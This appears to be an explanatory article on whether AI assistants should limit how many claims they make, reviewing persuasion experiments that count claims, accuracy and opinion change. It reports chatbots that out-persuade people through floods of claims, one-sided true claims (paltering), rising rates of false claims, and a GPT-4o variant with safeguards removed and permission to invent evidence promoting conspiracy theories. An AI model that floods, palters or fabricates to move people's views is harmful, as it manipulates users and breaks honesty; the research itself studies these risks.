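# Should AI assistants limit how many claims they pack into an argument?

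## What does it mean to flood an argument with claims?

Claim-flooding means supporting a conclusion with more claims than the audience can weigh or check, whether or not the claims are true. Debaters, lawyers and campaigners did it long before chatbots existed. It matters for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude because they can write twenty supporting facts faster than a person can read two. When someone agrees after reading such a reply, an observer can't easily tell whether they weighed the case or gave up on checking it.

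### The Gish gallop

The best-known form of claim-flooding is the "Gish Gallop," named after Duane Gish, a biochemist at the Institute for Creation Research who made a career of debating scientists about evolution. Eugenie Scott, an anthropologist, coined the term in *Debates and the Globetrotters* (Scott, 1994). She ran the National Center for Science Education, an American group that defends the teaching of evolution, and was trying to talk scientists out of accepting Gish's invitations. In the usual format, she wrote, the creationist speaks for 45 minutes or an hour and makes far more errors than an opponent could answer. In *Confronting Creationism* (Scott, 2004), she explained that the name honored the tactic's "most avid practitioner."

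*Debating the ICR's Duane Gish* (Trott, 1994) is an eyewitness account of Gish's debate with the astronomer Carlson Chambliss at Kutztown University in Pennsylvania on March 14, 1994. Gish had already debated more than 300 times and gave nearly the same talk each time. It centered on a challenge to explain how a butterfly could evolve. Chambliss declined, saying butterflies were not his field, and answered very few of Gish's other points. Trott, who was on Chambliss's side, also faulted him for arrogance, unreadable slides and not having studied transcripts of Gish's earlier debates. So the number of claims was one of several reasons Chambliss did badly.

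The tactic works because a claim takes seconds to make and much longer to refute. Scott gives the example of a creationist who remarks, in one sentence, that the famous paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould has said the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. The scientist debating him must then explain that Gould was talking about the pace of evolution and never doubted that it happened, and that a famous scientist's word doesn't settle the question anyway. Many in the audience will need some basic biology before either point makes sense, and by then the creationist has moved on to radiometric dating.

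Answering only some of the claims doesn't help much either, because each unanswered claim counts in the galloper's favor, however weak it is. In what Scott called the "Yeah, but..." syndrome, listeners accept the replies about fossils and dating but go home wondering why nobody addressed polonium halos.

In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini coined the adage that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. He meant this more as a joke than a measurement, but the gap can be wider than tenfold. Jeff Yates, a Radio-Canada journalist who covers disinformation, spent three days fact-checking a COVID-19 video that he said took its maker 15 minutes to produce.

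Scott proposed a tighter debate format, in which a speaker gets ten minutes on a single topic, the opponent gets five to rebut, and the first speaker gets two to reply. She said the Institute for Creation Research always refused it. In 2004, she also suggested debating in writing, where both sides have unlimited time and room for references.

A conversation with an assistant is also in writing, but it lacks the opponent who, in Scott's written debate, had the knowledge and motive to refute claims on the audience's behalf. A person alone with an assistant has to do the refuting themselves. Even without a time limit, checking claims takes a lot of work, as Yates's three days show.

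### False claims, weak claims and one-sided true ones

For about its first fifteen years, the phrase "Gish gallop" was used mostly in arguments about creationism. *Gish gallop* (2024), an entry on the etymology site Wordorigins, traces its spread into other disputes from about 2010, and into coverage of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign by 2012. As the phrase spread, people began to use it for three different things, and each applies differently to an honest assistant.

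In everyday use, flooding an argument means making **many false claims**. When Scientific American (2024) accused Donald Trump of a Gish gallop in his June 2024 debate with Joe Biden, it defined the tactic as "an avalanche of nonsense presented as fact." Making many false claims is worse than making one, but even one is a fault. An assistant that never states what it believes to be false will not do this on purpose, and we don't need a separate rule about quantity to condemn it.

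A speaker can also pile up points that may each be accurate but barely support the conclusion. *Gish gallop* quotes the physicist Greg Gbur on a web page that offered 24 "counterexamples to relativity." Gbur thought its writers were counting on readers to be impressed by the amount of evidence and not look closely at any of it. He also judged every item misleading, incoherent or dishonest, so the page is only partly an example of this tactic. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) lists "argument quantity" as a persuasion strategy, separate from "argument quality," and describes it as giving "numerous shallow but detailed arguments." An assistant could flood a reader this way without writing a single false sentence, though a critic who examined the points one at a time would find each one weak.

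A writer can flood an argument with true claims chosen to favor one side. In 1997 Nathan Zohner, a 14-year-old in Idaho, gave 50 classmates a report on the dangers of dihydrogen monoxide, a chemical name for water. The report said that the substance corrodes metal, can cause severe burns, and is found in the tumors of cancer patients. Forty-three of the 50 voted to ban it. As Mental Floss' *The 14-Year-Old Who Convinced People to Ban Dihydrogen Monoxide* points out, the report described water's dangers accurately, so a line-by-line fact-check would have found no errors. The unfamiliar name accounted for much of the effect, however, so the vote doesn't show how persuasive the list of dangers would have been by itself.

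Scott never thought a gallop had to contain false claims. Abcarian (2023), in *Why no one should ever debate Trump or RFK Jr*, quotes her describing it as spewing out "a ton of information, accurate or not," that the opponent has no chance of refuting in the time available. Scott also told Abcarian about a debate in which the cell biologist Kenneth Miller used the method on Gish himself, rattling off reasons why science does not support creationism. Gish complained that this was unfair and asked for more time, which the moderator refused. The story comes from Gish's opponents, who enjoy telling it, but if Miller's reasons were as good as they believe, then sound claims can be just as hard to answer in time as bad ones. Wordorigins records a separate name for a torrent of accurate and relevant information, "squid ink," which is much less widely used.

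The hard case for an assistant that never lies is an argument made of true claims that all favor one side. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which a recent OpenAI model was instructed to argue one side, in favor of assigned policies, in short conversations with British adults. Among the 509 people who received no warning about the chatbot, average support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. The model made about eight claims per conversation, and an automated fact-checker rated 96% of them accurate. The fact-checker scored each claim separately, so it could not detect what the chatbot had left out. Creating a false impression with a selection of true statements is known as paltering.

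### Counting claims

Judging whether an assistant makes too many claims requires a way to count them. A fact-checkable claim, or "claim" for short, is a statement that evidence could show to be true or false. The claim count is the number of claims in a reply or conversation, and the claim rate is the number per 100 words.

Here is an invented paragraph, 60 words long, about two invented towns:

> Millbrook should close its main street to cars. Aldersey closed its own in 2019, and shop takings there rose by 8 percent within a year. The bus company supports the plan, and two of the street's three parking lots stand half empty. Imagine walking to the bakery without hearing an engine. Surely a town as pretty as this deserves quiet.

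It contains four claims:

1. Aldersey closed its main street to cars in 2019.
2. Shop takings there rose by 8 percent within a year.
3. The bus company supports the Millbrook plan.
4. Two of the three parking lots on Millbrook's main street stand half empty.

The claim count is 4 and the claim rate is about 6.7. The opening sentence is a recommendation, the bakery sentence is an invitation to imagine something, and the last is a value judgment, so none of them counts as a claim. Automated tools make much the same distinction. Claimify, the tool introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), splits an answer into sentences and uses a language model to drop or rewrite each one so that only verifiable content remains. *DecMetrics* (2025) notes that a tool may mark a model down unfairly if it treats examples and hypotheticals as claims.

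The count depends partly on judgment. A stricter reader would split the parking sentence in two, since it also asserts that the street has three lots, and would count 5 claims. More importantly, the count leaves out the claim that closing the street *caused* Aldersey's takings to rise, because the paragraph plainly implies it but never states it. The argument depends on that claim more than on any in the list.

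The main experiments on AI persuasion count claims by machine. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from chatbot messages. As a check, two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of those messages, and their averaged counts correlated with the model's at 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This is good evidence that the human and machine counts agree on which messages contain more claims, but weaker evidence that they agree on totals, because a model that always found half as many claims as the fact-checkers would still correlate perfectly with them. Comparisons between experimental conditions are therefore more reliable than absolute counts, which matters for any proposal to limit arguments to a fixed number of claims, such as five.

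The 2025 paper calls its measure "information density," and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses "claim density." Both terms refer to the number of claims per conversation, which is a count, although "density" suggests a rate. Count and rate can move in opposite directions. In the 2026 experiments, an AI free to write at its usual length made about 37 claims per conversation, and one held to short messages made about 12. Estimating the words per conversation from average message length and number of turns gives a rate of roughly 2 claims per 100 words for the unrestricted AI and a little over 3 for the restricted one.

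A reply's length and claim count don't by themselves show whether it floods an argument. Suppose a patient asks for every known side effect of a drug and gets a list of forty. The reply is long and makes many claims, but the patient asked for all of them, and the assistant isn't pushing the patient toward a conclusion. Now suppose the patient asks which of two drugs to take, and the assistant answers, "Trials in Osaka, Lyon, Porto and Graz all found the newer drug safer." That sentence makes four claims in thirteen words. A patient in a waiting room can't check any of them and doesn't know whether other trials found the opposite, though a cardiologist who knows the literature could quickly weigh the same sentence.

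Claim-flooding depends on the reader as well as the text, but a claim count measures only the text. The count is still a useful proxy because researchers can compute it for thousands of conversations, and nobody has a comparable way to measure what a given reader can check.

### Why the question arises for assistants

AI assistants can flood an argument with claims more easily than people can, most obviously because they write faster. Some competitive debaters train to speed-read their arguments aloud, but the elite debaters in the 2026 experiments typed replies averaging 54 words and took about 95 seconds over each. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second. An assistant can therefore produce a flood of claims about as easily as a short answer. *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion*, a Bloomberg Opinion column from December 2025 carried by The Star, called the result Gish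 galloping.

Training may push the same way. Developers ask people to rate candidate replies, fit a second model (a reward model) to predict those ratings, and train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If people give higher ratings to replies with more facts, assistants will learn to supply more facts even if no one decided that they should. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to pick, at each turn, whichever of at least twelve candidate replies it predicted was most likely to change the listener's mind. With open-source models this added an average of 1.15 claims per conversation, though the reward model was selecting for belief change and not for the number of claims. Ordinary assistants are trained on what people like rather than on what persuades them, so the result is suggestive at most.

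The two remedies under consideration are caps and flags. A cap limits how many claims an assistant offers for a conclusion, and the limit could be a fixed number or could depend on the reader and the stakes. A flag marks a single claim as uncertain, disputed by experts, or impractical for the reader to check. An assistant under a cap still has to choose which claims to keep, and it could choose the four trials that favor the newer drug. Flags let an assistant keep all its claims, but the reader then has to read the flags too.

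## Do more claims make an AI more persuasive?

A cap on claims would help most if the number of claims itself changes people's minds. Most of the evidence on this comes from two sets of experiments led by Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. In both, conversations with more claims changed opinions more. But the replies with more claims also differed in other ways, such as length, so it's harder to say the claims were the cause.

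### The 2025 experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments on British political issues between December 2024 and May 2025 and published them in *Science* in December 2025. In each one, participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, chatted with an AI for two to ten turns, and then rated the statement again. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers instructed the AI to argue for the statement, except in a control group, where it chatted about something harmless such as cats or iPhones. The persuasive effect is the average final agreement among people the AI tried to persuade minus the average in the control group, in percentage points.

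The researchers report 76,977 participants, but this total counts some people more than once. In all, 42,357 different people discussed 707 issues with 19 language models, ranging from small open-source models to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, two of the most capable models of early 2025.

The researchers also randomly gave the AI one of eight prompts. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt told it to concentrate on facts and evidence. Other prompts told it to:

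- tell stories
- draw out the person's own views before arguing ("deep canvassing")
- appeal to the person's moral values ("moral reframing")
- show that other people agree ("norms")
- argue in the style of a parliamentary debate
- choose freely among all of these methods

The information prompt was the most persuasive, with an average effect of 10.60 points across the experiments, compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. That 2.26-point gain was larger than the gain from giving the AI personal details about the participant (0.43 points) and the estimated gain from training a model with ten times as much computing power (1.59 points).

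The information prompt also produced the most claims. These are the figures from the third experiment, which used only commercial models:

| Prompt | Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect compared with the basic prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | +2.8 |
| Free choice | 12.4 | +1.9 |
| Debate | 12.8 | +1.2 |
| Basic | 4.3 | 0 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Norms | 12.0 | −0.9 |
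| Moral reframing | 2.1 | −1.8 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −3.5 |

Across the eight prompts and all three experiments, each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion is much less certain because there are only eight prompts to compare. The published estimate is 0.77, where 1 would mean that the prompts fall exactly on a line, but the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. (In the July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.) Claim count could therefore explain nearly all of the difference between prompts or very little of it.

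In a separate analysis, the researchers estimated the average claim count for every combination of model, training, prompt and personalization they had tested, and used it to predict how far opinions moved. Claim count explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between combinations, and 75% among models that had their developers' own final training, such as GPT-4.5. These percentages apply only to differences between combinations, because most of the differences in how far individual people moved have nothing to do with which AI they talked to.

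The researchers also used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. In those, the AI made 22.5 claims on average and the persuasive effect was 15.9 points, compared with 5.6 claims and 9.4 points across the whole dataset.

All these results rely on GPT-4o's claim counts, which a confident or formal style might have inflated. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with participants' agreement that "I feel like I learned a lot" in place of the claim count. The correlation with persuasion was higher, at 0.90, with a narrower interval of 0.55 to 1.00, so a counting error is an unlikely explanation. But people whom an AI has just persuaded may say they learned a lot because it persuaded them, so the check is weak evidence about cause and effect.

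### Where more claims didn't help

Some of the 2025 results don't fit the idea that more claims mean more persuasion. In the table above, the norms prompt led to almost three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was slightly less persuasive. Many of those extra claims were probably about how many people hold an opinion. Such claims are easy to count and check, but they seem to persuade less than evidence about the policy itself.

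Models that made more claims were not always more persuasive. With the information prompt, Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation and had a persuasive effect of 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 made 22 claims and had an effect of 15.5 points. Participants also felt they had learned less from Grok-3 than from GPT-4.5. Grok-3 made more than three times as many claims as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which made 11, but its effect was only 1.4 points larger. Grok-3's claims were also much less accurate than those of the other models, but the data don't show whether that made it less persuasive.

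Each extra claim also seems to add less persuasion as the number of claims grows. In the first two experiments, the information prompt produced about six more claims than the basic prompt and increased persuasion by between 1.4 and 2.7 points. In the third, it produced more than 17 extra claims and increased persuasion by 2.8 points. The comparison is imperfect because the experiments used different models and, in part, different issues. But if the pattern holds, the first few claims account for most of the persuasive effect, and a cap would have to be low to make much difference.

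An AI can become more persuasive without making many more claims. The reward model that chose among candidate replies raised the persuasive effect of open-source models by 2.32 points while adding 1.15 claims. At 0.30 points per claim, the added claims would account for only about a third of a point. The rest must have come from other features of the replies, such as which claims they included or how well they answered the participant.

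### AI against champion debaters

The 2025 experiments compared AI models with each other. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with people, who can't produce facts nearly as fast. Participants chatted by text about one of ten British policy questions, without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI models all used the information prompt.

The human persuaders included 132 ordinary members of the public, 19 professional canvassers, 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still beat every group, leading the public by 8.2 points, the canvassers by 5.9, the top tournament performers by 5.6, and the debaters by 4.6.

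The researchers then tried two ways of closing the gap, starting with coaching the debaters. Forty-three of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them chat with the AI, see how far each of their own past conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said in their place. Afterward, their messages were 19% longer, and they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a rise of 54%. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

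The second way was to limit the AI to human length and speed. It had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep its messages about as long as a debater's. Language models are bad at hitting a word count, so the researchers changed each model's target every day to bring its overall average close to the goal. For example, if a model had averaged 60 words halfway through the experiment and the goal was 51, they would set its target to 42 for the remaining messages. Individual messages could therefore still be long or short.

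This restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12 and erased its lead over the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI. Their conversations lasted the same number of turns, so the unrestricted AI wasn't more persuasive just because it kept people talking longer.

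Participants rated their partners afterward. The restriction lowered ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much people learned by about 11.8 points each on a 100-point scale. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell less, by 6.8 and 6.4 points, and people found the restricted AI more humanlike. We would expect this pattern if the restriction made the AI less persuasive mainly by taking away information. However, a short message will usually seem less informative and less well argued than a long one, whatever the reason it persuades less.

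Hackenburg and colleagues also plotted persuasive effect against average claim count for 13 conditions, covering the different groups of humans and AI models. Claim count explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. They plotted claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts the same as going from 20 to 40. This is consistent with the shrinking benefit of extra claims in the 2025 data.

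The 89% fit from 2026 isn't comparable to the 44% from 2025, because the 2026 conditions range from ordinary people typing by hand to the best AI models, and these differ in much more than how many claims they make. The fit was just as good among humans alone, but there were only four groups, and so few points can fall close to a line by luck.

The analysis of individual conversations is more useful. After adjusting for the number of claims and excluding the restricted AI, the researchers found that humans were only 0.9 points less persuasive than AI, a difference they couldn't distinguish from zero. So whatever gives AI its advantage over people closely tracks the number of claims.

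### Total claims or claims per word?

The 2026 experiments also help to show whether persuasion follows the claim count or the claim rate. The word counts per conversation in this table are rough estimates:

| | Words per message | Turns | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Claims per 100 words | Persuasive effect compared with unrestricted AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
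| Unrestricted AI | 294 | 6.5 | about 1,900 | about 37 | about 1.9 | 0 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 6.4 | about 350 | about 12 | about 3.4 | −4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 4.7 | about 280 | about 4.6 | about 1.7 | −4.1 |

The restricted AI made by far the most claims per word, yet it was less persuasive than the unrestricted AI. So persuasiveness is associated with the total number of claims rather than their density. A limit of three claims per 100 words would have allowed the more persuasive AI and blocked the less persuasive one. An assistant could also meet such a limit by padding its replies.

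The last row of the table doesn't fit a simple theory that more claims make an argument more persuasive. The debaters' figure of 4.6 is an estimate, based on the report that an extra 1.6 claims was a 54% increase. If it's about right, the restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, in messages of about the same length, but was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or were better at responding to the person they were talking to. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the restricted AI in their analysis of individual conversations, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, though this could also be chance.

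### Claims, length and delay

The restriction on the AI reduced the number of claims in its messages, but it also made them shorter and slower, and either of those changes could have made them less persuasive.

A longer reply has more room to explain a point, answer an objection or connect the argument to what the other person said, without necessarily adding claims. A delay of a minute and a half might irritate or bore people, and it gives them time to think of counterarguments. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's long, fast messages may have left people less chance to evaluate what it said. The experiment did not include an AI that wrote short messages instantly or one that wrote long messages slowly, so it could not separate the effect of length from the effect of speed.

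Some evidence suggests that the number of claims matters more than length. When the researchers put the number of claims and the number of words into the same statistical model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion, which is a good reason to doubt that length is the whole explanation. But nobody randomly assigned the number of claims in those conversations. A persuader who makes many claims may know the subject better, or may be talking to someone who keeps asking for evidence. The comparison also provides no evidence about the delay.

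The 2025 experiments have a different weakness. The information prompt told the AI to use facts and evidence, which changes the kind of argument the AI makes as well as the number of claims in it. An AI with this prompt might persuade more people because it gives one excellent piece of evidence that the AI with the basic prompt leaves out. The researchers assigned prompts at random, so we can be confident that the information prompt caused more persuasion than the basic one, but we can't tell whether the number of claims was the reason.

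Neither set of experiments varied only the number of claims. Researchers could try to do that by writing replies of equal length, sending them after equal delays, and putting three claims in some and twelve in others. But they would have to fill the remaining space in the three-claim replies. Vague remarks would make those replies worse for reasons unrelated to the number of claims, while fuller explanations would mean the experiment no longer isolated that number. The version with fuller explanations would, however, be closer to a test of a sensible cap, which would replace many brief claims with a few well-explained ones.

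More evidence from other teams would also help. The same lead author ran both sets of experiments, with paid participants in Britain recruited through the same website. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a chatbot gained 12.6 points with about eight claims per conversation, which suggests that an AI doesn't need to make a large number of claims to be persuasive. Hackenburg's restricted AI made about 12 claims and had a persuasive effect of roughly 10 points. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different issues, models and ways of counting claims.

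It's likely that giving people more information is part of what makes AI persuasive, and the number of claims is a good marker of how much information they get. It's still unknown how much a cap on claims would reduce persuasion if replies stayed the same length.

### Newer models make more claims

Newer models make more claims, which matters if claims do add to persuasion. Researchers believe that the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o are the same size and differ only in their later training. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, with prompts other than the information prompt, the older version made 2.9 claims per conversation and the newer one made 9.4. The persuasive effect rose from 8.5 points to 11.8. With the information prompt, the number of claims rose from 11 to 28.

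The models in the 2026 experiments, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, averaged 37 claims per conversation, or almost six per message. The average across all the 2025 experiments was 0.7 per message. Most of this eightfold difference arises because the 2025 average includes very small models and prompts that led the AI to tell stories or ask questions. A fairer comparison is with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which averaged 28 claims per conversation, though the two studies didn't count claims in exactly the same way.

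These numbers show that a fixed cap on claims would restrict recent models much more than those of 2024. A limit of ten claims per conversation would have had little effect on the older GPT-4o, even when it was told to use facts. But all these models were told to persuade, so the numbers don't measure how many claims an assistant makes when someone asks it an ordinary question.

### Do the effects last?

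Persuasion is much more worrying if it lasts. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues waited a month, then recontacted some of the participants who had talked to GPT-4o, and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants from the 2026 experiments rate the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still larger, but only by 1.5 points.

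At the follow-up, the AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans had. So there is no sign that people quickly dropped the opinions they took from the AI, as we might expect if they had adopted them only because they couldn't keep up with the argument. But the follow-up didn't compare AI conversations with many claims to those with few, so it isn't direct evidence about claim-flooding. The experiments also tested only one conversation or a handful, while people who use an assistant every day might hear the same arguments many times.

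### Opinions and actions

Changing what someone thinks doesn't always change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. In two experiments, with 17,950 responses in total, participants talked to an AI for about seven minutes. To sign, they then had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition.

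The AI raised the share of people who signed the petitions by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the information prompt, which had been the best way to change opinions in 2025, had no advantage here. In the first experiment, it increased *support* for the petitions almost three times as much as other prompts did, yet it raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the others. In the second, it came last of the eight strategies tested, raising signing by 16.2 points. The most effective strategy, which let the AI combine all the others, raised signing by 23.7 points, and getting people to make a specific plan for when and how they would act raised it by 21.2.

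Support for the petition also rose more where participants reported learning more, with correlations of 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second. But the correlations between reported learning and signing the petition were slightly negative and could easily be due to chance.

These results are a reason not to treat claim count as a general measure of an AI's influence, though they are less decisive than they look. Hackenburg and colleagues used the information prompt and people's reports of how much they learned as stand-ins for the number of claims. The correlations also compare only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. And although the fact-heavy strategy came last among the eight, it still raised signing by 16 points.

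The researchers suggest that changing minds and getting people to act are different tasks. In their data, opinions moved most among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose most among people who already had. Someone who already opposes facial recognition needs a reason to sign now rather than more facts about it.

Facts may work better when they are about the action itself. In the last of their 2026 experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and instructed an AI to persuade them to donate some of it to Save the Children by describing what individual donations achieve. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers who had worked for a firm that used to raise money for the same charity. The researchers didn't test an AI with a different strategy, so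 we can't tell how much the facts contributed. But the result makes it hard to argue that information affects only opinions.

A cap on claims would therefore probably limit an assistant's influence over undecided people more than its influence over people who already agree with it. An assistant trying to get supporters to sign or donate could stay well under the cap and ask them to make a plan.

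## Does it still work when the claims are true?

For an assistant that never lies, the link between claim count and persuasion matters only if true claims also persuade people. Many of the claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were false. If the false claims caused most of the persuasion, a rule against lying would solve most of the problem, and caps and flags would add little.

### Accuracy falls as claims multiply

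To measure accuracy in the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate every claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of the claims did. The fact-checkers who had checked the claim counts also rated accuracy, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84.

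A smaller share of claims was accurate where models made the most claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the information prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. In the 500 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted would be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across the whole dataset.

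Training that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Using a reward model to pick the most persuasive reply lowered the accuracy of open-source models by 2.2 percentage points. OpenAI's later training of GPT-4o, which also made it more persuasive, lowered its accuracy by 12.5 points. Training open-source models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 points but had no clear effect on persuasion.

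The information prompt lowered the percentage of claims that were accurate but raised the number. The March 2025 GPT-4o made 28 claims per conversation with that prompt, about 17 accurate and 11 inaccurate. It made 9.4 with other prompts, about seven accurate and two inaccurate. With the information prompt, it therefore gave people more than twice as many accurate claims and about five times as many inaccurate ones, and either increase could explain why it persuaded them more.

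### Did the false claims do the persuading?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the false claims were probably a by-product. In one test, they told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-source model, to use fabricated information. It was 0.7 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. But the test is weak evidence about whether false claims persuade, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

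Their other test is more informative. They compared all the combinations of model, prompt and training in the 2025 experiments, and found no sign that those with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. This result is only a correlation, but it covers many more conditions. One possible explanation for the inaccurate claims is that a model asked for many facts uses the well-established ones first, then moves on to ones it has wrong.

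Participants in the 2026 experiments hardly noticed when claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues asked them whether their partner had "lied or made things up," and their answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasion between conditions, compared with 89% for the total number of claims. If people had recognized the false claims as false, the accurate count should have been the better predictor. The gap is weak evidence, because there were only 13 conditions and the two counts largely rise and fall together. But it fits the researchers' separate finding that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion.

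Experience with an unreliable AI doesn't help much either, unless people find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people went on to follow the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, people followed the unreliable AI no less often than the reliable one.

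All this suggests that an AI limited to true claims would still be persuasive. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot, which was persuasive and almost entirely accurate, is further evidence. But they didn't compare it with a less truthful version, so their experiment can't show how much persuasiveness a chatbot loses by being accurate.

### Telling a model to stick to the truth

The best evidence on that drawback comes from Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who answered between 25 and 75 went on to chat with an AI, which the researchers had randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. They then rated their belief again.

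A fact-checking model rated 91% of these theories false and 2% true, so an AI arguing for them was almost always pushing people toward a false conclusion.

The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version, both with permission to invent evidence. The third used the standard version without that permission and added a truth constraint, an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

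| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Change in belief when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it | False claims when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard with truth constraint | +4.55 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In this table, "false" means the fact-checking model scored the claim below 40 out of 100. The changes compare each person's belief before and after the conversation. There was no control group, because earlier experiments of this kind had found that chatting with an AI about something unrelated hardly changes belief in conspiracy theories.

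Without the truth constraint, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them. With it, the model lost more than 60% of its power to promote them and little or none of its power to debunk them. (The drop from 12.9 to 11.0 points could be chance.)

Costello and colleagues didn't preregister the third experiment separately, so they call its results exploratory. Its participants were also about 11 years younger on average than those in the second experiment, but if they had simply been harder to persuade, debunking should have become much less effective too. A more important limitation is that the researchers removed permission to lie and added an instruction to be truthful at the same time, so the fall from 11.9 to 4.55 reflects both changes. Adding the same instruction to an ordinary assistant, which has no permission to lie, would probably make less difference.

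Developers also can't assume that a model will follow an instruction to stick to facts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which chatbots given this instruction argued for candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Most of their claims were accurate, but some weren't, and chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

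### Why the effect shrank

The truth constraint changed how GPT-4o argued and also made it less likely to argue for the theories at all. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was supposed to, compared with 85.2% under the constraint. Costello and colleagues read 60 of the conversations in which the model hadn't tried, and found that it often started by laying out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average.

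In the conversations where the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, or roughly 7.8 points. We can use this figure to estimate how much each change contributed:

- Weaker persuasion when the model argued for the theory took the effect from 11.9 points to about 7.8, a loss of about 4.1.
- Failing to argue for the theory took it from about 7.8 to 4.55, a loss of about 3.3.

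So the model's failure to argue its assigned side accounts for a little under half of the fall, although Costello and colleagues say the fall came largely from this failure. The model failed this way in only about one conversation in seven, but the effect was big because those conversations moved people in the opposite direction.

The 64% figure is uncertain. GPT-4o probably abandoned the theories with the least evidence behind them, which would leave the easier ones and make true claims look more persuasive than they are. On the other hand, the researchers judged compliance from the model's first substantive message, so a conversation in which it began by supporting the theory and later reversed its position would still count as compliant and pull the average down.

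### The same number of claims, much less persuasion

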